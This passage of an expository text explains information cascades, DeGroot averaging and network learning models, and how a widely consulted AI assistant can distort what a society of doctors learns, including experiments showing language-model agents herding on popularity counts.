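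The timing of the AI's verdict matters as much as its accuracy. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that the best-informed people should ideally decide last, since they can then break a mistaken cascade instead of starting one. Suppose the doctors form their cascade first and only then learn the verdict of the 80% AI. If it agrees with them, nothing changes. If it disagrees, the evidence for the cascade falls from 1.69 to 0.31, and the next doctors go by their own signals again. Adding up the cases gives a long-run accuracy of about 0.90, ten points higher than when all the doctors see the same AI's verdict at the start.

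### What people do in experiments

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the basic theory in a laboratory experiment published in 1997. One urn held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and another held one *a* and two *b*. The experimenters picked an urn at random. Participants took turns drawing a ball in private and announcing which urn they thought it came from, and they were paid for a correct guess. Each draw was a signal that was right two-thirds of the time, so by the formula above, a cascade should be right 80% of the time.

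In 56 rounds, the early guesses leaned far enough to one side to make a cascade rational, and a cascade formed in 41 of them. Participants in those rounds followed earlier guesses against their own draws, and sometimes the whole group settled on the wrong urn. No cascade formed in the other 15 rounds, which suggests that some people trust their own evidence more than they should according to the theory. This makes their own guesses somewhat less accurate, but it gives the people after them more information.

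Lu and colleagues checked their model against 480 sequences of judgments from an earlier experiment. In each sequence, 11 people judged in turn whether a news story was real or fake. Each person recorded an initial judgment, saw the earlier participants' answers, and then gave a final judgment. A third of the sequences had no AI. In another third, participants saw an AI's prediction before forming their initial judgment, and in the rest they saw it afterwards. The AI was right 75% of the time, and unaided participants were right 51.5%.

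Perfectly calibrated people would have given the AI's prediction the weight of about 18 of their own impressions, and would all have copied it. Participants who saw the prediction after making an initial judgment gave it, on average, about half the weight of that judgment, but 3.5 times the weight of one earlier participant's answer. Those who saw it first gave it the weight of about six earlier answers. A minority trusted the AI enough to cascade immediately. When the AI was wrong, the groups' final answers were right well under half the time.

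By the rule above, these participants should have deferred to the AI more. Their caution kept their own impressions in the record, but those impressions contained almost no information. With signals right 51.5% of the time, a herd without an AI should be right about 53% of the time, and the groups without one were right about 54% of the time. The AI was right 75% of the time. A majority vote would have needed about 500 such people to match it, assuming the same fake headlines don't fool most of them.

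In simulations, Lu and colleagues found that relying too much on a weak AI did more harm than relying too little on a strong one. Giving different users AIs with independent errors kept the crowd better informed, though the correlations between real models reported in the last section would limit the benefit. They also suggest calling in an expert whenever a cascade is slow to form, because people's private signals contradict a mistaken AI more often. But the delay is only weak evidence of a mistake. If private signals are right 70% of the time and the AI is right 65% of the time, a cascade forms after an average of 2.2 decisions when the AI is wrong and 1.6 when it is right.

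### Private evidence that can outweigh any consensus

The cascades above last forever because no doctor has a signal strong enough to break one. The strongest signal is worth 0.85, and a cascade starts once the public evidence exceeds that. Economists call private beliefs *bounded* when there is such a limit, and *unbounded* when evidence of any strength can turn up, however rarely. In *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, Smith and Sørensen (1996) prove that a herd can settle on the wrong action only if private beliefs are bounded. With unbounded beliefs, people still end up acting alike, but a person with strong enough evidence would always have acted differently, so the herd isn't a cascade.

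For example, suppose the probabilities doctors would assign to a drug being safe, based on their own evidence alone, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An AI that is right 99% of the time wrongly declares the drug safe. Only a doctor whose own evidence puts the probability of safety below 1% will overrule it. About 2% of doctors have such evidence when the drug is harmful, compared with 0.01% when it is safe. So if the first doctor in line refuses to prescribe, the public probability that the AI is right falls from 99% to 33%.

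The difficulty is that, on average, at least 50 doctors will prescribe the drug before one refuses, compared with at least two or three if the AI had been right 80% of the time and doctors had trusted it accordingly. The wait for a refusal also grows with each prescription, which adds slightly to everyone's confidence. A shared assistant therefore delays this safeguard but doesn't remove it, provided that the rare doctor with overwhelming evidence acts on that evidence.

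Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026), in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, show how many mistakes the delay can cause. When private beliefs are unbounded, only a finite number of people ever choose wrongly. But the expected number can still be infinite, because very long runs of mistakes are not rare enough to keep it finite. This happens with the evenly spread beliefs in the example. They also consider a planner who sees everyone's actions and decides what to tell each new person. For a broad class of signals, if the expected number of mistakes is infinite without the planner, it stays infinite whatever the planner discloses. When people receive more precise information about others, they rely on it more, so their own actions reveal less of what they privately know.

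By the same reasoning, an assistant's designers could not make learning efficient just by choosing which of other people's actions to show. A planner could make it efficient by offering to pay people who go against the crowd. Brandl and colleagues show that the planner would rarely have to pay and could keep total spending as low as desired, but would need an unlimited budget to make the offers credible.

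Unbounded beliefs also guarantee less when people want different things. Smith and Sørensen's published version (2000) describes an outcome in which different types of people split between two actions forever and nobody can learn anything decisive from the record. A doctor who sees colleagues divided over a drug may not know whether they disagree about its risks or have patients with different needs.

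### Who sees whom

Real doctors don't see every earlier decision. *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues, 2008) models people who each see only some of those who decided before them. A finite group is *excessively influential* if infinitely many later people have a chance, not shrinking toward zero, of seeing only its members. Society never fully learns the truth if such a group exists, but it does if there is no such group and private beliefs are unbounded.

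This condition allows a small group that everyone sees, as long as people also see others. Such a group is harmless in the long run because rational people know that everybody watches it and take that into account. So a society can still learn when everyone consults the same assistant. But if many people consult nothing else, and its developer trained it once on a fixed body of text, the people who wrote that text are an excessively influential group. Regular updates or live web search would add newer decisions, but these help only if they carry some private evidence.

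With bounded beliefs, most networks fail to pool what people privately know, including the network in which everyone sees all earlier decisions. The exceptions that Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues found depend on some people seeing very little. These people have to rely on their own signals, so their decisions keep adding evidence for everyone who sees them. A doctor in a remote clinic with no colleagues or journals might be one such person. An AI assistant would improve the doctor's decisions but remove this source of evidence, which is one argument for holding back advice from some people.

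Stubbornness, like isolation, can protect against herding. Haddadan and Gao add a few agents who report their own signals whatever others have said, and these agents break up the herds. An assistant also weakens this protection if it persuades these agents not to report their own signals.

### Reports richer than yes or no

Cascades arise when choices are too coarse to reveal everything people know, and Banerjee points out that herding disappears if choices do reveal it all. For instance, if each person gives a best guess of some quantity, and later people can work out the signal behind each guess, the guesses converge on the truth.

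In the doctors' case, stating probabilities would be enough to reveal each doctor's private signal. After two colleagues have prescribed, a third doctor would put the probability that the drug is safe at 93% with a favourable signal and 70% with an unfavourable one. If the doctor had instead heard only from an AI that is right 80% of the time, and it had declared the drug safe, the probabilities would be 90% and 63%.

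An assistant could strengthen this protection by asking doctors about their cases and their confidence, and recording both. It would weaken the protection if it drafted a note for a doctor with serious doubts that called the drug safe without mentioning them. Some choices will stay coarse regardless. Banerjee's example is machines that come in only a few sizes, and a patient either takes a drug or doesn't.

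Many coarse choices can also combine to reveal detailed information. In Haddadan and Gao's model, people rank a list of items by comparing two at a time, and each comparison can end in its own mistaken herd, but the top of the ranking can still be recovered. For example, if 20 drugs are compared in pairs and signals are right 70% of the time, each comparison settles on the better drug with probability 0.845. The best drug then wins about 16 of its 19 comparisons, while a middling one wins about half. This depends on the herds making independent mistakes. If people started every comparison from the same assistant's verdict, a bias towards one drug could tilt all 19 of its comparisons in its favour.

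### Fresh public evidence

A cascade rests on very little evidence, however many people join it. After a million prescriptions, the evidence that the drug is safe is still only a lead of two signals. If a public test no more reliable than one doctor's signal suggests the drug is unsafe, the lead falls to one, and the next doctor whose own signal is unfavorable will act on that signal. Bikhchandani and colleagues argue that this is why fashions and medical habits can reverse suddenly, and why the number of people who already smoke is no reason to skip research on smoking.

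They also simulated a line of 1,000 people whose private signals are right 75% of the time and who break ties by tossing a coin. With no public signals, the cascade at the end of the line was correct with probability 0.81. An average of one public signal over the whole sequence raised this to 0.86, and an average of ten raised it to 0.98. If independent public signals keep arriving, people eventually settle on the right choice.

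The more people trust the AI, the more fresh evidence it takes to break an AI-led cascade. If they think it is right 80% of the time, one contrary test as reliable as a doctor's signal is enough to make them consider their own evidence again. If they think it is right 95% of the time, they need three such tests. The number of people who have followed the AI makes no difference, as long as everyone understands why they followed it. Observers who count each follower as a separate judgment will need far more evidence to change their minds.

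An assistant may well strengthen this protection overall, because it can tell every doctor who asks about the drug that there is a new trial. But this depends on someone still running trials, and on the assistant giving a new result enough weight against everything written before it.

### A limit on learning from actions

In the models so far, each person has one signal and decides once. Real doctors keep seeing patients, which should help. In *The Social Learning Barrier*, Brandl (2025) studies how fast people learn when they receive a new private signal every period and see what their neighbours did in the previous one. They can all eventually learn the truth because their own evidence keeps growing.

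Brandl measures the speed of learning by the rate r at which the chance of a mistake shrinks, roughly as e^(−rt) after t periods. If n people with independent and equally informative signals shared all of them, they would learn n times as fast as one person alone. But when they see one another's actions and not one another's signals, the slowest learner's rate can't exceed a fixed limit. That limit depends on how informative each person's signals are, regardless of the number of people, the network or their strategies. As the group grows, almost all of its private information therefore goes unused.

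The reason is a conflict between acting correctly and informing others. To make very few mistakes when a drug is safe, a doctor must keep prescribing it whenever colleagues do, even after a run of bad cases. But if all doctors are that reluctant to stop, there is some chance they will all keep prescribing a harmful drug forever. They can avoid this only by acting on their own cases fairly often, which leads to more mistakes when the drug is safe.

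The limit holds even when everyone sees everyone's actions, so an assistant that only summarised what doctors prescribe could not lift it. Sharing evidence can lift it, because Brandl finds that in a variant where rational people also see their neighbours' signals, the limit depends on the size of the largest neighbourhood. An assistant might act as a very large neighbourhood if doctors told it about their cases and it passed the details on to others.

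### Herding among language models

Language models increasingly work in groups where one agent's output is another's input, so they can herd without any people involved. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* by adapting Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose songs to download, with or without seeing how often others had downloaded them.

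The new experiment used 168,480 agents running on 13 models, with one model in each group. Each agent received a persona with its own musical tastes, saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, 1,440 agents did this without any information about the others, while 16 groups of 720 agents each worked in sequence and saw a running count of earlier recommendations. In half of these groups, the most recommended songs also appeared at the top of the list.

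In every model, agents who saw the counts made different recommendations from agents who chose independently. When agents saw only the counts, the average shift on the paper's measure of divergence was about nine times as large as in the human experiment. When the songs were also ranked, it was about four times as large. Early luck strongly affected which songs became popular. In all 13 models with ranked lists, and in 12 of 13 without them, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did.

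The human groups tended to recover. In 15 of 16, choices in the second half matched the songs' independent appeal more closely than choices in the first half. Among the language models, the average change was close to zero when the lists were ranked. This would make sense if the agents' own judgments had little influence on their choices compared with the counts, since a herd corrects itself only when enough members act on something other than what the others chose.

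The comparison with people is rough, because people heard the songs while the models read lyrics, and people could choose how many to try. Letting agents pick 12 songs instead of four reduced herding. There was also no right answer, so the experiment shows that early choices can take over a group but not how much accuracy the group loses as a result. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level of divergence with ranked lists, so today's stronger models may do better still. But less herding did not ensure that a group corrected itself.

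## Averaging neighbours' beliefs when one AI listens to everyone

People in the cascade models work out what each earlier decision reveals. This is hard even for a few doctors deciding in turn, and nearly impossible once people talk back and forth. A doctor who hears the same opinion from three colleagues can rarely tell whether the colleagues relied on three sources or one. A simpler theory assumes that people don't try to work this out and just move towards the opinions around them. The question is then how much of their private knowledge survives.

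### The DeGroot rule

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a rule in which each person repeatedly replaces their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs of the people they listen to, usually including themselves. If person i gives person j the weight Tᵢⱼ, and each person's weights add up to 1, then

p(t + 1) = T p(t)

where p(t) lists everyone's beliefs after t rounds. The weights never change.

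The three estimates of a malformation rate in the first section were 9%, 12% and 18%. Suppose doctor A puts two-thirds of the weight on her own belief and one-sixth on each of the other two doctors' beliefs. Doctors B and C each put half on their own belief and half on A's.

| Round | Doctor A | Doctor B | Doctor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | 12.0% | 18.0% |
| 1 | 11.0% | 10.5% | 13.5% |
| 2 | 11.3% | 10.8% | 12.3% |
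| 3 | 11.4% | 11.0% | 11.8% |
| Long run | 11.4% | 11.4% | 11.4% |

The consensus is always a weighted average of the initial signals, and the weights are the *influence weights*. To find them, look for weights that give the same total before and after a round of averaging. This means that each person's influence equals the sum of their listeners' influence, with each listener's share multiplied by the attention that listener pays:

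sⱼ = Σᵢ sᵢTᵢⱼ

In the example, A's influence is 0.6 and the others have 0.2 each. The equation holds for A because ⅔ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.6. She has three times the influence of either colleague even though her evidence is no better.

A consensus is guaranteed if attention links everyone to everyone else, directly or through others, and beliefs don't cycle. (Two doctors who adopt each other's opinion every round would swap forever.)

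Averaging can be fully rational in the first round. If signals have independent, normally distributed errors, weighting them by precision follows from Bayes' rule. Keeping the same weights in later rounds is a mistake, because by then each colleague's opinion contains other people's signals. The next section deals with this double counting.

### When a crowd is wise

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, ask when people who simply average their neighbours' beliefs reach the truth. In their model, everyone starts with an independent, unbiased signal. They call a society wise if its consensus gets arbitrarily close to the truth as the society grows without limit, and they prove that this happens exactly when the influence of the most influential person shrinks to zero.

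If every signal has error variance σ², the variance of the consensus is σ² times the sum of the squared influence weights. That sum can't exceed the largest weight, so it approaches zero if the largest weight does. But if someone keeps a quarter of the influence, a quarter of that person's error stays in the consensus however many others there are.

When links run both ways and people give equal weight to all their neighbours, each person's influence is proportional to their number of neighbours. Suppose n people each know two others and one celebrity, who listens to all of them. The celebrity has n links and the others have 3n between them, so the celebrity has a quarter of the total influence, however large n is.

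More generally, a society is not wise if some group of fixed size receives at least a fixed share of everyone else's attention, even indirectly. For example, if everyone else gives 10% of their attention to the same five professors, the professors together have at least 9% of the influence, even if they listen only to people outside the group.

This standard is stricter than the one in the last section because DeGroot learners, unlike rational people, don't take a small group's popularity into account. Golub and Jackson cite experiments on three-person networks in which people updated fairly well in some situations but did worse with repeated observations and with indirect information of uncertain origin.

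An assistant that everyone consults receives a fixed share of each person's attention. Whether this makes a society unwise depends on where the assistant's answers come from.

### An AI that reads everyone's beliefs

In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu and colleagues add an AI aggregator to the DeGroot rule. The AI has no evidence of its own. In each round it takes a weighted average of people's current beliefs:

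m(t) = Σᵢ αᵢpᵢ(t)

The *training weights* αᵢ add up to 1 and represent how heavily each person's views count in the training data. The AI then moves its output part of the way towards this average:

a(t + 1) = ρa(t) + (1 − ρ)m(t)

A low ρ means fast updating. At ρ = 0.1 the AI replaces 90% of its output each round, and at ρ = 0.9 it replaces 10%. People meanwhile combine what they hear from each other with what the AI tells them:

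pᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − βᵢ) Σⱼ Tᵢⱼpⱼ(t) + βᵢa(t)

Here βᵢ is person i's *reliance* on the AI. The AI's first output is an average of the private signals people had before talking to each other. In that first round people talk only to each other, and they start using the AI in the second.

Everyone again converges on one belief. Acemoglu and colleagues derive it exactly:

consensus = (α + zT) p(0) / (1 + the sum of z's entries)

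z = (1 − ρ) α [I − (I − B)T]⁻¹

B is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are each person's reliance on the AI, and I is the identity matrix. The term αp(0) is the AI's first reading of the private signals. The inverse matrix expands into a series with one term for each later round. Each term is the AI's reading, in that round, of signals that have so far travelled only through human conversation. The consensus is a weighted average of the first reading and these later readings.

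The AI only passes on what it reads, so in this model its effect on a society's wisdom depends on whose beliefs it reads. Its popularity alone does not make the society unwise. Suppose a fixed number of prolific writers keep 30% of the training weight while the population grows. If everyone's reliance on the AI is 0.5 and ρ is 0.9, those writers end up with at least a quarter of the influence on what society believes.

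### City doctors and rural doctors

Acemoglu and colleagues draw most of their conclusions from a society with two groups, a majority and a minority. People have more links within their own group, a tendency known as *homophily*.

Suppose the majority is 200 city doctors, the minority is 100 rural ones, and homophily is 5, meaning that two doctors in the same group are five times as likely to be linked as two in different groups. If half of same-group pairs and a tenth of mixed pairs are linked, a city doctor has about 100 city contacts and 10 rural ones, while a rural doctor has about 50 rural contacts and 20 city ones. City doctors therefore give 10/11 of their attention to their own group, and rural doctors give 5/7.

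A doctor's influence is proportional to their number of links. City doctors have 200 × 110 = 22,000 links in total and rural doctors have 100 × 70 = 7,000, so city doctors have 22/29, or 75.9%, of the influence but make up 66.7% of the doctors. Homophily favours the majority because its members have more people of their own kind to link to.

Suppose the city doctors' signals average 1 and the rural doctors' average 0, so that the consensus equals the city doctors' combined influence. The efficient benchmark is then 0.667 and the consensus without AI is 0.759, so the learning gap is 0.092.

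Now add an AI on which everyone has a reliance of 0.5. If its training weights are proportional to group size, its first reading is 0.667, exactly the benchmark. Its later readings average 0.717, because homophily has by then started to favour the city doctors. When reliance is equal, the later readings have a combined weight of (1 − ρ)/β, compared with 1 for the first reading. This is 0.2 under slow updating (ρ = 0.9) and 1.8 under fast updating (ρ = 0.1):

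slow: (0.667 + 0.2 × 0.717) / 1.2 = 0.675

fast: (0.667 + 1.8 × 0.717) / 2.8 = 0.699

If the AI instead gives 90% of its training weight to the city doctors, the first reading is 0.9 and the later ones average 0.823.

| Training weight on city doctors | No AI | Slow AI (ρ = 0.9) | Fast AI (ρ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% (proportional) | 0.759 | 0.675 | 0.699 |
| 90% | 0.759 | 0.887 | 0.850 |

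At both updating speeds, proportional training does better than no AI and 90% training does worse. With equal reliance, the consensus lies between the training weight and the consensus without AI, and slow updating keeps it closer to the training weight. Slow updating is therefore better when the training weights are good and worse when they are bad.

Here, a fast-updating AI reduces the learning gap over a wider range of weights than a slow one. The fast AI does so if it gives the city doctors between 47% and 76% of the weight, while the slow one must give them between 56% and 76%.

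### The speed theorem

The case against fast updating depends on the two groups relying on the AI to different degrees. Keep the training weights proportional and vary only the reliance:

| Reliance of city doctors | Reliance of rural doctors | Slow AI | Fast AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.699 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.712 | 0.784 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.656 | 0.627 |

In the second row, the fast AI is worse than no AI. Rural doctors take 90% of each new belief from the AI, so their own signals soon disappear from what they say. City doctors still talk mostly to each other, so their signals persist. A fast AI keeps re-reading these conversations, which soon contain mainly city signals. A slow AI still relies largely on its first reading, from when the rural signals were intact.

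This makes it hard to choose training weights for a fast AI without knowing who relies on it. If city doctors hardly use the AI, a fast one (ρ = 0.1) has to give them less than 48% of the weight to avoid increasing the learning gap. If city doctors depend on it almost completely and rural doctors hardly use it, it has to give city doctors more than 62%. No weight meets both conditions. At ρ = 0.9 the limits are 69% and 58%, so any weight between them, including the proportional 67%, helps whatever the pattern of reliance. The two limits cross at a ρ of about 0.69.

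Acemoglu and colleagues' main theorem generalises this. They fix the relative size of the groups, but let homophily vary within a range and each group's reliance take any value between 0 and 1. They look for training weights that reduce the learning gap in every such environment. They prove that if the AI updates faster than some threshold speed, the weights that always help have *measure zero*, meaning that a weight picked at random has zero probability of being one of them. If it updates more slowly, some range of weights always helps.

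In their proof, the threshold is a ρ of at least 0.5, and it can be much higher. The theorem requires a range of homophily whose upper end is more than 20 times the ratio of the group sizes. If the majority is twice as large as the minority, the upper end must exceed 40, and at that level city doctors would give nearly 99% of their attention to other city doctors. For a range of 5 to 41, the threshold is about 0.98, so an AI that replaced a tenth of its output each round would count as too fast. Acemoglu and colleagues note that these bounds on homophily are sufficient but not necessary, and the same conflict appears in the calculation for a homophily of exactly 5, which is far lower.

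A weight fails the theorem's test if it does slight harm in a single extreme environment, even if it does a lot of good in all the others, so the theorem doesn't prove that fast updating makes societies less well informed. Acemoglu and colleagues show in an appendix that if a particular society's homophily and reliance are known, there is always an interval of training weights that reduces its learning gap, at any updating speed. Slow updating makes safe weights possible, but a developer still has to choose one of them.

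The model also doesn't specify how long a round lasts. If people discuss a subject daily and a developer retrains its model once a year, the AI is slow by this standard. An assistant that searches the web before answering may be fast even if nobody has retrained it.

### Tilting the training data

Developers can change the training weights more easily than the way people talk, so it matters what happens when those weights are wrong in either direction. Acemoglu and colleagues study this question for the case where both groups rely on the AI equally.

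If the AI's weight on the majority is above a cutoff, it increases the learning gap at any speed and any level of homophily, and the gap grows as the groups become more separate. The cutoff is π²/(π² + 1) when the majority is π times as large as the minority, which makes it 80% for the doctors. Without AI, the city doctors' influence would approach this cutoff if homophily became extreme, so an AI above it always pulls towards the city more than conversation does.

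This result holds only if both groups rely on the AI equally. If city doctors have a reliance of 0.9, rural doctors have 0.1 and homophily is 5, a fast AI with 81% of its weight on the city doctors brings the consensus to 0.740, slightly better than no AI. The city doctors take so much from the AI that their own signals fade from later readings, which offsets their larger weight in its training.

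Tilting towards the minority is less predictable. For low enough reliance, Acemoglu and colleagues prove that giving the minority more than half the weight helps only when homophily is moderate. For example, suppose a fast AI gives the rural doctors 60% of the weight and everyone's reliance on it is 0.1:

| Homophily | Consensus without AI | Consensus with AI | Effect on the learning gap |
|---|---|---|---|
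| 1.2 | 0.680 | 0.650 | Slightly larger |
| 5 | 0.759 | 0.677 | Much smaller |
| 100 | 0.798 | 0.472 | Larger |

When the groups mix freely, there is little bias to correct, so the AI overcorrects. When they hardly mix, conversation between them is too weak to offset even light use of the AI, and the consensus moves towards the training weights. At moderate homophily, the tilt roughly cancels the majority's advantage. But at a reliance of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the same tilt would also overshoot at a homophily of 5, giving 0.526.

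A developer who wants to correct for underrepresentation therefore needs to know how separate the groups are and how much they rely on the AI. When these are unknown and updating is slow, matching training weights to population shares is safer. If the groups rely on the AI equally, this matching helps at every level of homophily, because the consensus must then fall within a range that has the benchmark at one end.

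### What a wrong weight costs

The values 1 and 0 make influence easy to read, but they also make the damage look larger than it would usually be. In the model, every doctor's signal is unbiased and independent. If each has an error of 10 percentage points, the city and rural averages will typically differ by only about 1.2 points, so how a society weights them hardly matters.

The AI makes the consensus only slightly less accurate, as measured by the sum of the squared influence weights. Without AI, the 300 doctors' consensus is as accurate as an ideal average of 289 doctors. With a slow AI that gives the city doctors 90% of the weight, it is as accurate as an ideal average of 246. The typical error rises from 0.59 to 0.64 percentage points. With or without the AI, the error goes to zero as both groups grow, so the society is wise in Golub and Jackson's sense.

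Wrong weights make the average much less accurate when members of a group share an error or know something the other group doesn't. For instance, rural doctors may all see a side effect that is common in farm workers. But in such cases the simple average may also be the wrong benchmark. If each group shares a single error of the same size, there are effectively only two judgments to combine, so the best weights are 50% each even though one group is twice as large. An AI trained in proportion to population would give the larger group too much weight. Acemoglu and colleagues' results about which weights shift influence still hold in such a society, but their results about which shifts improve learning do not.

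### Separate systems for separate topics

Their comparison of local and global AI starts from groups that do know different things. Only city doctors have signals about one topic, say a hospital procedure, and only rural doctors have signals about the other, say a farm chemical. Everyone starts with a belief of 0 about the topic they have no signals about. The signals are scaled so that the efficient answer is 1 on both topics.

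A *local aggregator* handles one topic and trains only on the group that has evidence about it. People in that group also rely on it more than outsiders do. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, at any updating speed, two such systems improve learning on both topics compared with no AI. They also prove that replacing them with a single global AI, which uses the same training weights for both topics, makes learning worse on at least one topic.

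For the 300 doctors, suppose reliance on each local system is 0.5 in the informed group and 0.3 in the other, and reliance on the global AI is 0.5 everywhere:

| System | Hospital procedure | Farm chemical |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient benchmark | 1 | 1 |
| No AI | 0.759 | 0.241 |
| One global AI, proportional weights, slow | 0.675 | 0.325 |
| Two local AIs, slow | 0.976 | 0.915 |
| Two local AIs, fast | 0.907 | 0.691 |

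The proof relies on the global AI using the same weights for both topics. On the hospital procedure, the consensus equals the city doctors' influence, and on the farm chemical it equals the rural doctors' influence. These influences add up to 1, so the two learning gaps do too, whatever the weights. The gaps also add up to 1 without AI. Local systems reduce both gaps, which brings the total below 1, so the global AI must do worse than local systems on at least one topic. In this example it does worse on both.

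Most of this advantage comes from training each local system on the people with first-hand evidence. If the system for the hospital procedure trained on rural doctors instead, with the same reliance and slow updating, the consensus would be 0.10, far worse than with no AI. A professional body may know which doctors have first-hand evidence about a procedure, but perhaps nobody knows yet which doctors have it about a new side effect, where pooling matters most.

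The global AI's disadvantage is that it must use one set of weights for everything. It would produce the same results as the local systems if it could give all the weight on each topic to the informed group and people relied on it in the same way. A large language model can partly do this, since its answer about a farm chemical draws mainly on text about farm chemicals, and rural doctors probably write more of that. The theoretical model also treats uninformed doctors as if they had reported a rate of zero, whereas most people with no evidence on a subject write nothing about it. The theorem is therefore a stronger argument against uniform weighting than against large, general-purpose systems. It would still apply where people with no direct evidence, often commentators, write most of the text.

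Leaving out uninformed people's zeros would not by itself restore the benchmark. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) studies a version of the DeGroot rule where some people start with no opinion. The network then divides into territories around the people who have signals, and a signal's weight depends on how well connected its territory is. As a result, even networks that would be wise if everyone had a signal may use only a fraction of the available signals.

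### If evidence keeps arriving

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a mistaken consensus is permanent because no evidence arrives after the first signals. In other models, people receive new signals. *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (2025) describes several in which people first update on their own evidence by Bayes' rule and then average the result with their neighbours' beliefs.

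Now suppose that in the doctors' case everyone's reliance is 0.5, and that in each round doctors also put 10% of the weight on fresh, unbiased evidence from their own patients. Any mistake then fades eventually, whatever the training weights. Without AI, an error shared by everyone halves in about 7 rounds. If the AI shares the error too, this takes about 10 rounds with a fast AI and about 35 with a slow one, because the slow AI keeps repeating what people used to believe.

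So the model's main argument for slow updating is reversed if the aim is to correct a mistake as evidence comes in. Slow updating keeps conversation from distorting old signals, but it also delays new ones. Which effect matters more depends on the subject. A drug sold for fifty years, for example, is closer to Acemoglu and colleagues' setting than one that reached pharmacies last month.

The benefit of slow updating also depends on the assumption that the AI first reads people's beliefs before they have talked. If it arrived after five rounds of conversation, proportional training with slow updating would bring the consensus to 0.751 instead of 0.675, hardly better than the 0.759 without AI. By then the two groups mostly agree, and the AI cannot recover what the rural doctors originally thought. Real assistants nearly always arrive after people have talked, although old case notes and letters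 in their training data may preserve some early signals.

### If the AI adds something of its own

In the model, the AI's only errors are ones already present in what it reads. Suppose instead that its first output is wrong by 10 points and everyone's reliance is 0.5. The share of this error that stays in the consensus is β/(β + 1 − ρ). The consensus is then off by 8.3 points with a slow AI and 3.6 with a fast one, so this change also reverses which speed does better.

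An AI that kept to its own answer regardless of what people believed would have more influence still. Everyone would end up agreeing with it even if they gave it only 1% of the weight in each round, though they would take about 69 rounds to move halfway to its answer.

Some language models may behave a little like this. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) had models discuss questions over several rounds in networks with set weights. The models reached a consensus that depended very little on their starting positions, whereas the DeGroot rule predicts a weighted average of those positions. But *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) cites mixed evidence. In one study, models failed to reach the consensus that DeGroot's rule predicts, while in others that rule or a close variant described small groups well. These studies looked at models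 talking to each other, so they are only indirect evidence about an assistant trained on what people write.

Retraining can also make errors grow, according to Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*. They track the average distortion in what people believe and the distortion in what the AI produces, each of which feeds the other. In each round, people get a share μ of their information from the AI and the rest from each other. Conversation multiplies distortion by a factor A, checking removes a share δ of it, and a regulator filters out a share κ of the AI's errors. Distortion dies out if

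(1 − δ) × [(1 − μ)A + μ(1 − κ)] < 1

For example, if people get 40% of their information from an unfiltered AI and conversation amplifies distortion by a factor of 1.2, checking has to remove about 11% of the distortion each round.

This condition doesn't depend on the speed of retraining. At the boundary between growth and decline, people and the AI have the same level of distortion, so it doesn't matter how quickly the AI's level moves towards theirs. Speed affects only how fast distortion grows or fades. This is consistent with the speed theorem, because Bos and Bosi measure only the size of errors, not their direction, so opposite errors can't cancel. The explosive growth they describe also requires A to be above 1. If conversation passed distortion on without amplifying it, any amount of checking would make it fade.

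### If people adjust how much they rely on the AI

The doctors in the model never change how much they rely on the AI, although its output becomes less informative with each round. With proportional training, the AI's first output is the efficient benchmark, so doctors who knew this would adopt that value, 0.667, and stop there. The small gaps of 0.008 and 0.032 in the worked case arise only because the doctors keep averaging their neighbours' opinions with AI output that already reflects them. Users who knew the weights could also correct for lopsided training, much as an observer can subtract a known assistant's answer from people's reports, but developers seldom publish such exact information.

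The speed theorem depends less on this assumption than the results on tilted training do, because it covers every fixed pattern of reliance. But it doesn't cover reliance that changes as people learn, an extension Acemoglu and colleagues leave to future work.

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulated 400 people who repeatedly faced a task and chose whether to solve it alone, accept an AI's answer unchecked, or check the AI's answer. They adjusted their trust in the AI according to how well it did, and could also learn from their contacts' experience.

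In a simulation by Biswas, sharing experience made people's trust more alike but barely affected how much they overrelied on the AI. An index of unchecked use, weighted by how wrong the answers were, stayed at 0.30–0.31 in two kinds of network, with or without a correction for hearing the same source several times. It rose to about 0.51 when seeing others accept unchecked answers made people more willing to do the same. Biswas intends the simulation to isolate mechanisms, not to forecast outcomes, so the direction of the change matters more than its size.

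If this mechanism operates within groups, homophily could produce the unequal reliance that makes a single fast AI hardest to train well. Rural doctors might come to rely on the AI heavily if they mostly see other rural doctors accept its answers, while city doctors who see colleagues checking it might not. Experience could narrow the difference, but only if doctors find out when the AI was wrong. Biswas's simulated users reliably find this out only by checking. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model nobody ever learns the true answer, so experience would give even a doctor willing to rely on the AI less no reason to do so.

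## Counting the same evidence twice

People who give their neighbours' opinions the same weight in every round of discussion are *double counting*. They treat evidence they have already counted as new when it comes back by another route. An AI that learns from its users creates a short route for their own evidence to return to them.

In a simple example, two doctors consult an AI that has no evidence of its own. As in the first section, the public belief is that a drug has a 10% chance of being harmful. Doctor A has seen a run of births that is three times as likely if the drug is harmful than if it is safe, so she puts the chance at 25%. Doctor B has no patients on the drug and stays at 10%. In each round, the AI adds up the evidence that the two doctors' current beliefs seem to reflect. Each doctor then adds the AI's total to their first-hand evidence, treating that total as if it came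 from somebody else's patients.

| Round | Runs of births A counts | A's belief | Runs of births B counts | B's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 25% | 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 4 | 90% | 3 | 75% |
| 3 | 8 | 99.9% | 7 | 99.6% |

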